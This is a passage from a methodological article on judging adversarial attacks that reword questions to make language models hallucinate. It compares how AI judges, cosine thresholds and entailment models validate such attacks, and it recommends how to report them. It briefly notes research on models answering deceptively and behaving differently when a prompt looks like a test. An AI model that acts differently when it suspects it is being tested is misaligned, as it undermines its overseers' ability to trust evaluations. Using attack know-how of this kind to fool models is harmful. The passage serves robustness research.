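|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, which replaces words | Open | 1% | Below 1% | 6% |
| GCG, which replaces tokens | Open | 10% | 3% | 19% |
| PAIR, which rewrites the question | Open | 15% | 16% | 31% |
| SECA, which rewrites the question | Open | 32% | 23% | 49% |
| SRA, which adds up to three tokens | Open | 45% | 30% | 65% |
| PAIR | Closed | 18% | 20% | 43% |
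| SECA | Closed | 27% | 22% | 57% |

The attacks that rewrite whole questions did much better than those that replace words. This is partly because PAIR and SECA use an equivalence judge during the search, so their rewordings have already passed a similar test. GCG and AutoDAN use only cosine similarity until the end.

SRA has the highest success rates on the open models, but it doesn't reword anything. In one case it added the letter "A" after a question about the suspected cause of an earthquake. Llama 3.2 1B then treated the question as multiple choice, made up four options and picked a wrong one. This error is a real weakness, but it shows little about how models handle different wording.

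The judge also accepted some rewordings that arguably changed the question:

- GCG changed "total number of shares of common stock" to "total number per share of common stock". The model replied that it was unable to answer, which is a reasonable reply to the new question.
- SECA changed a question about the competitors of an investment company to one about competitors that "belong to the same industry", which could exclude some of the correct answers.

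Replies like "unable to answer" made up 56% of the failures that SECA caused in open models and 23% of those it caused in closed models. The attacks on open models mostly aimed for this reply, so many of the "hallucinations" were refusals to answer rather than invented facts.

The samples are small. The paper reports using 100 questions per dataset, but its published success rates are consistent with about 50. The highest success rate on a closed model, 70% for GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, would then be 26 of 37 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 54% to 83%.

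### What happened at different cosine thresholds

Sharma and colleagues also ran GCG on FaithEval with six cosine thresholds and recorded the success rate before and after the judge's check.

| Threshold | Gemma 3 1B: raw | Rejected | Valid | Llama 3.2 1B: raw | Rejected | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.067 | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
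| 0.85 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.071 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.067 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

With a threshold of 0.75, GCG made Gemma fail on every question, but the judge rejected 93% of the rewordings, which left a valid success rate of 7%.

The paper describes the rejection rate as the share of raw successes that the judge rejected, but the table contradicts this. For Gemma at 0.95, that definition would give a valid rate of 0.933 × (1 − 0.867) = 0.124, while the table gives 0.067. The figures fit if the rejection rate is a share of all questions, because 0.933 − 0.867 is about 0.067. The judge therefore rejected 93% of raw successes for Gemma at 0.95 and 75% at 0.99. For Llama, it rejected 100% at 0.95 and 80% at 0.99.

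Sharma and colleagues chose 0.99 because it gave the highest valid success rate on both models. However, the fractions appear to come from only 12 to 15 questions per row. If so, Gemma had three valid successes at 0.99 and two at 0.80, while Llama had two at both 0.99 and 0.75. These differences are too small to identify a best threshold. The main experiment used more questions, and its valid success rate for Llama at 0.99 was 27% instead of 17%. The high rejection rate is a much firmer result, because the judge rejected at least three-quarters of the raw successes at every threshold.

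### Why a stricter threshold does not steadily raise valid success

The valid success rate is a product:

valid success rate = raw success rate × share of raw successes that keep the meaning

Raising the threshold removes candidates, so the first factor tends to fall. The second tends to rise, but only as far as cosine similarity tracks meaning. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Threshold | Raw success | Share that keep the meaning | Valid success |
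|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 10% | 80% | 8% |

Raising the cosine-similarity threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 reduces the number of successful attacks, but the remaining ones are no more faithful to the original text. This can happen when rewrites that reverse the original meaning score higher than those that restate it. At 0.99, the gain in faithfulness outweighs the loss of candidates, and at 0.999 almost no candidates remain.

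A looser threshold can do worse because GCG submits only one rewording per question, chosen for its effect on the target. With a loose threshold, that rewording often changes the question, even if a faithful one would also have worked. Every rewording allowed at 0.99 is also allowed at 0.75, so the looser threshold would always do at least as well if the attack tried every candidate and the judge checked every success. Submitting the ten most effective candidates to the judge would reduce this problem, but it would also give the judge more chances to accept one that changes the question.

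### How often AI judges agree with people

For the study of unfaithful answers, two annotators checked the judge on a sample the paper gives as 150 examples. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 between the judge and one annotator and 0.64 between the judge and the other, about the same as the 0.63 between the two annotators. Of the rewordings the judge accepted, one annotator rejected 19% and the other 11%. The published figures imply that the judge accepted about 20% of the rewordings the first annotator considered non-equivalent, and about 15% of those the second considered non-equivalent.

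Other researchers have compared AI judges with people on text that had not been selected by an attack. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how changes in wording affect models, compared GPT-4o's ratings of paraphrases with those of three people. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts and two Qwen2.5 models judged how similar in meaning the answers in each set of five were. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) filtered paraphrases with AI judges and an entailment model, then had five people check the ones that passed.

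| Source | Texts | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Adversarial questions | Kappa 0.68 and 0.64 |
| *Brittlebench* | Paraphrases, rated on a five-point scale | 83% exact, weighted kappa 0.68 |
| *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* | Sets of five answers | 66% exact, 91% within one point, weighted kappa 0.79 |
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | Paraphrases that passed the filters | Over 92% on every dataset |

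High agreement on ordinary paraphrases is weak evidence that a judge can catch bad ones. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o found only five failures among 2,400 samples, so a judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with it on only those five. An attack, by contrast, searches for texts that cause errors, and many of these will no longer mean the same as the original.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, directly tested whether AI judges catch bad edits. Crowd workers had edited restaurant reviews to change the opinion of either the food or the service, and other workers had labelled the results. Klein accepted an edit only if two AI judges both approved it. Together, the judges rejected 84% of the edits that had failed according to the workers' labels, but also half of those that had succeeded. Some of those rejections were for poor fluency or other changes that the labels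 did not cover.

Klein then planted errors in edits that both judges had already accepted. The table shows how often the judges still accepted these altered edits. It covers shop reviews in which a language model had added or removed a negation while trying to keep the opinion the same, with 50 edits per row.

| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B accepts | gpt-oss-120b accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
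| None (the same edit judged again) | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
| Words swapped, repeated or dropped | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The judges caught most reversals, which cosine similarity often misses. Small factual changes usually passed, partly because Klein's rule allowed minor changes and some of the planted ones were trivial. Allowing minor changes is reasonable for an attack on a sentiment classifier, but in question answering a changed date or amount can change the correct answer, so the judge would need a stricter instruction.

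Earlier AI judges were also lenient. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), ChatGPT tended to rate texts edited by word-replacement attacks higher than English teachers did, but still below unedited texts.

AI judges may also miss faults selectively. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that, in a set of sentence pairs that test grammar, AI validators flagged few of the pairs people reject. The pairs they did flag tended to be hard for language models. If the same is true of adversarial edits, an AI judge could remove good edits because they are hard for models, which would make the target model look more robust than it is.

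### How reliable entailment models are

Much of the recent evidence on entailment models comes from grouping short answers by meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that such groupings were 94% accurate. Most errors separated answers that meant the same, such as different ways of saying "I don't know". Such errors would lower an attack's valid success rate without adding false successes. *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that 8% of 200 pairs that a smaller entailment model had treated as equivalent were clearly not, a more dangerous error because it could add false successes.

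Short answers are an easy case because answers like "Paris" and "It's Paris" leave little room for a subtle change in meaning. On whole instructions, the entailment model Frias tried in place of cosine similarity scored an AUROC of 0.831 on one set of texts and 0.533 on another. A tester therefore needs to check an entailment model on the kind of text under attack.

### Verdicts and similarity scores

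Some attackers ask the AI judge for a similarity score and then apply a threshold, as Sultana and colleagues did. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) show how much such a score depends on the judge in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They changed one sentence in each Wikipedia passage by adding "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. Seven language models then scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100.

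All seven models gave negations the lowest average scores. For a single sentence and its negation, the averages ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement on encoders that give such pairs a cosine above 0.9. But the scores rose with passage length, much as cosine similarity does. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the judge, an attack that required a score of 90 could negate one sentence in almost any long passage.

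GPT-5.6 Sol's answer may be right, since most of the passage is unchanged and the prompt was about overall similarity. To check whether an attack has changed any important claim, researchers should ask the model that question directly or compare the texts sentence by sentence.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Gemma 4 gave passages with a negated sentence an average of 81 under the standard prompt, 91 when Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of the score bands, and 64 when they used the standard sentence-similarity scale. A threshold of 80 would accept a passage with the average score under the first two prompts and reject it under the third.

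### Adding edit distance or reading everything

*perturber* combines a judge, Llama-3.3-70B, with edit distance. The service offers 68 kinds of edit, and its developer checked it on 313 pairs of texts, with the judge assessing each pair three times. The judge found the same meaning in all pairs with changes to formatting, to conventions such as the style of quotation marks, or to the spaces and quotation marks around a text. It found the same meaning in 74% of pairs with changes to words, such as typos and synonyms. The share judged to have the same meaning averaged 67% across all edits designed to keep the meaning, and 15% across edits that add or change content.

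The gap between 67% and 15% shows that the judge separates the two groups, but some of its judgments are doubtful. It gave low scores to edits that leave the text reading the same to a person, such as replacing letters with identical-looking ones. It also accepted a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". The 313 pairs came from only six original texts, so the rates for each kind of edit are rough.

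The developer chose edit distance as the second measure because cosine similarity would largely duplicate the judge's verdict. Cosine similarity's rank correlation with the judge was 0.57, and edit distance's was −0.37. But edit distance can't show whether a heavily reworded question still has the same meaning, so it doesn't catch the errors that matter most for whole-sentence rewrites.

Another option is to read every edit. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) studied whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite 371 role-playing prompts to look more like real use. They didn't use cosine similarity to check the rewrites because they considered it unreliable for prompts that look like tests. Instead, a language model wrote notes on the changes, and the researchers then checked all 371 rewrites by hand.

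Even so, one of their published examples changes the task. The original prompt tells the model to play an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague, and asks for the employee's next line. In the rewrite, a user competing with the colleague asks how to make her look bad. A model might reasonably play the part in the first case and refuse to help in the second. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points after rewriting and refusals rose by 13, and changes like this one may explain part of the difference. Reading everything helps only if readers have a precise question to answer, such as whether the same reply would be right for both prompts.

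### How a good judge can accept many false attacks

Suppose an attack produces 100 candidates that fool the target, but only 10 of them keep the meaning of the original text. A judge that accepts 90% of these valid candidates and 5% of the invalid ones will accept, on average, 9 valid candidates and 4.5 invalid ones. A third of the attacks it accepts therefore change the meaning, even though it is right about 94.5% of all candidates.

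In general, if a share v of the candidates is valid, and the judge accepts a share s of the valid ones and a share f of the invalid ones, then

false share of accepted attacks = (1 − v)f / (vs + (1 − v)f)

The result depends heavily on v. The table applies the formula to the invented judge and to two sets of measured rates.

| Judge | Accepts valid | Accepts invalid | False share if 10% are valid | If 50% are valid | If 80% are valid |
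|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| Sharma and colleagues, first annotator | 88% | 20% | 67% | 19% | 5% |
| Klein, both judges, restaurant reviews | 50% | 16% | 74% | 24% | 7% |

In Klein's restaurant reviews, 83% of all the edits were valid, as were 94% of those the judges accepted. If the same judges checked an attack with only 10% valid edits, about three-quarters of the edits they accepted would be invalid. We therefore can't assume that a judge's precision on one set of texts will hold on another.

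A tester who knows s and f can correct for these errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing. If the judge accepts a share a of the candidates, the estimated valid share is

v = (a − f) / (s − f)

In the invented example, a is 0.135, so v = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is correct.

With a cosine threshold of 0.75, the judge accepted only 7% of GCG's rewordings on Gemma. If the judge wrongly accepts 15% to 20% of bad rewordings, it would be expected to accept more than 7% even if none were valid. Correcting for these errors puts the estimated share of valid rewordings below zero, so this row of the threshold table is compatible with no valid attacks. But the annotators' sample behind that error rate covered several attacks, and the judge may be better at rejecting GCG's clumsy edits.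 Annotators would have to label GCG's own edits to find out.

The correction also has a margin of error, which depends on how many examples people have labelled. In one case from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled examples, however many answers the judge assesses.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the estimate becomes unstable when s − f is small, and that one set of labels may not work for two models. On biology questions, one judge's s − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the harder of two case studies, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

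The same could happen when testers compare attacks. Suppose a word-replacement attack and a rewriting attack each produce valid candidates 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the valid ones from both. It also accepts 5% of the invalid word replacements, which are often clumsy, and 25% of the invalid rewrites, which are fluent. In total, it accepts 22% of the word replacements and 38% of the rewrites. Correcting both with f = 0.05 gives 20% and 39%, so the rewriting attack seems to produce valid candidates almost twice as often, although the true rates are equal.

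### What a report should state

These calculations need figures that many reports of attacks leave out. A report should give at least the following:

- The raw success rate, the number of edits the judge checked and the number it accepted. Each rate also needs a clear denominator, which would have prevented the confusion over rejection rates in the threshold test.
- The exact question put to the judge, and whether it saw the correct answer. The report should also say whether the attack used the same judge during its search.
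- The shares of valid and invalid edits that the judge accepts, measured on hand-labelled successes from the same attack. A random sample of ordinary paraphrases is too easy.
- The corrected valid success rate with a confidence interval, calculated separately for each attack in a comparison.

If the judge accepts only a few dozen attacks, people can read them all. In the invented example, they would read 13 or 14 accepted edits, remove the wrongly accepted ones, and keep nine of the ten valid attacks. To estimate how many valid attacks the judge rejected, they would also need to read a sample of its rejections.
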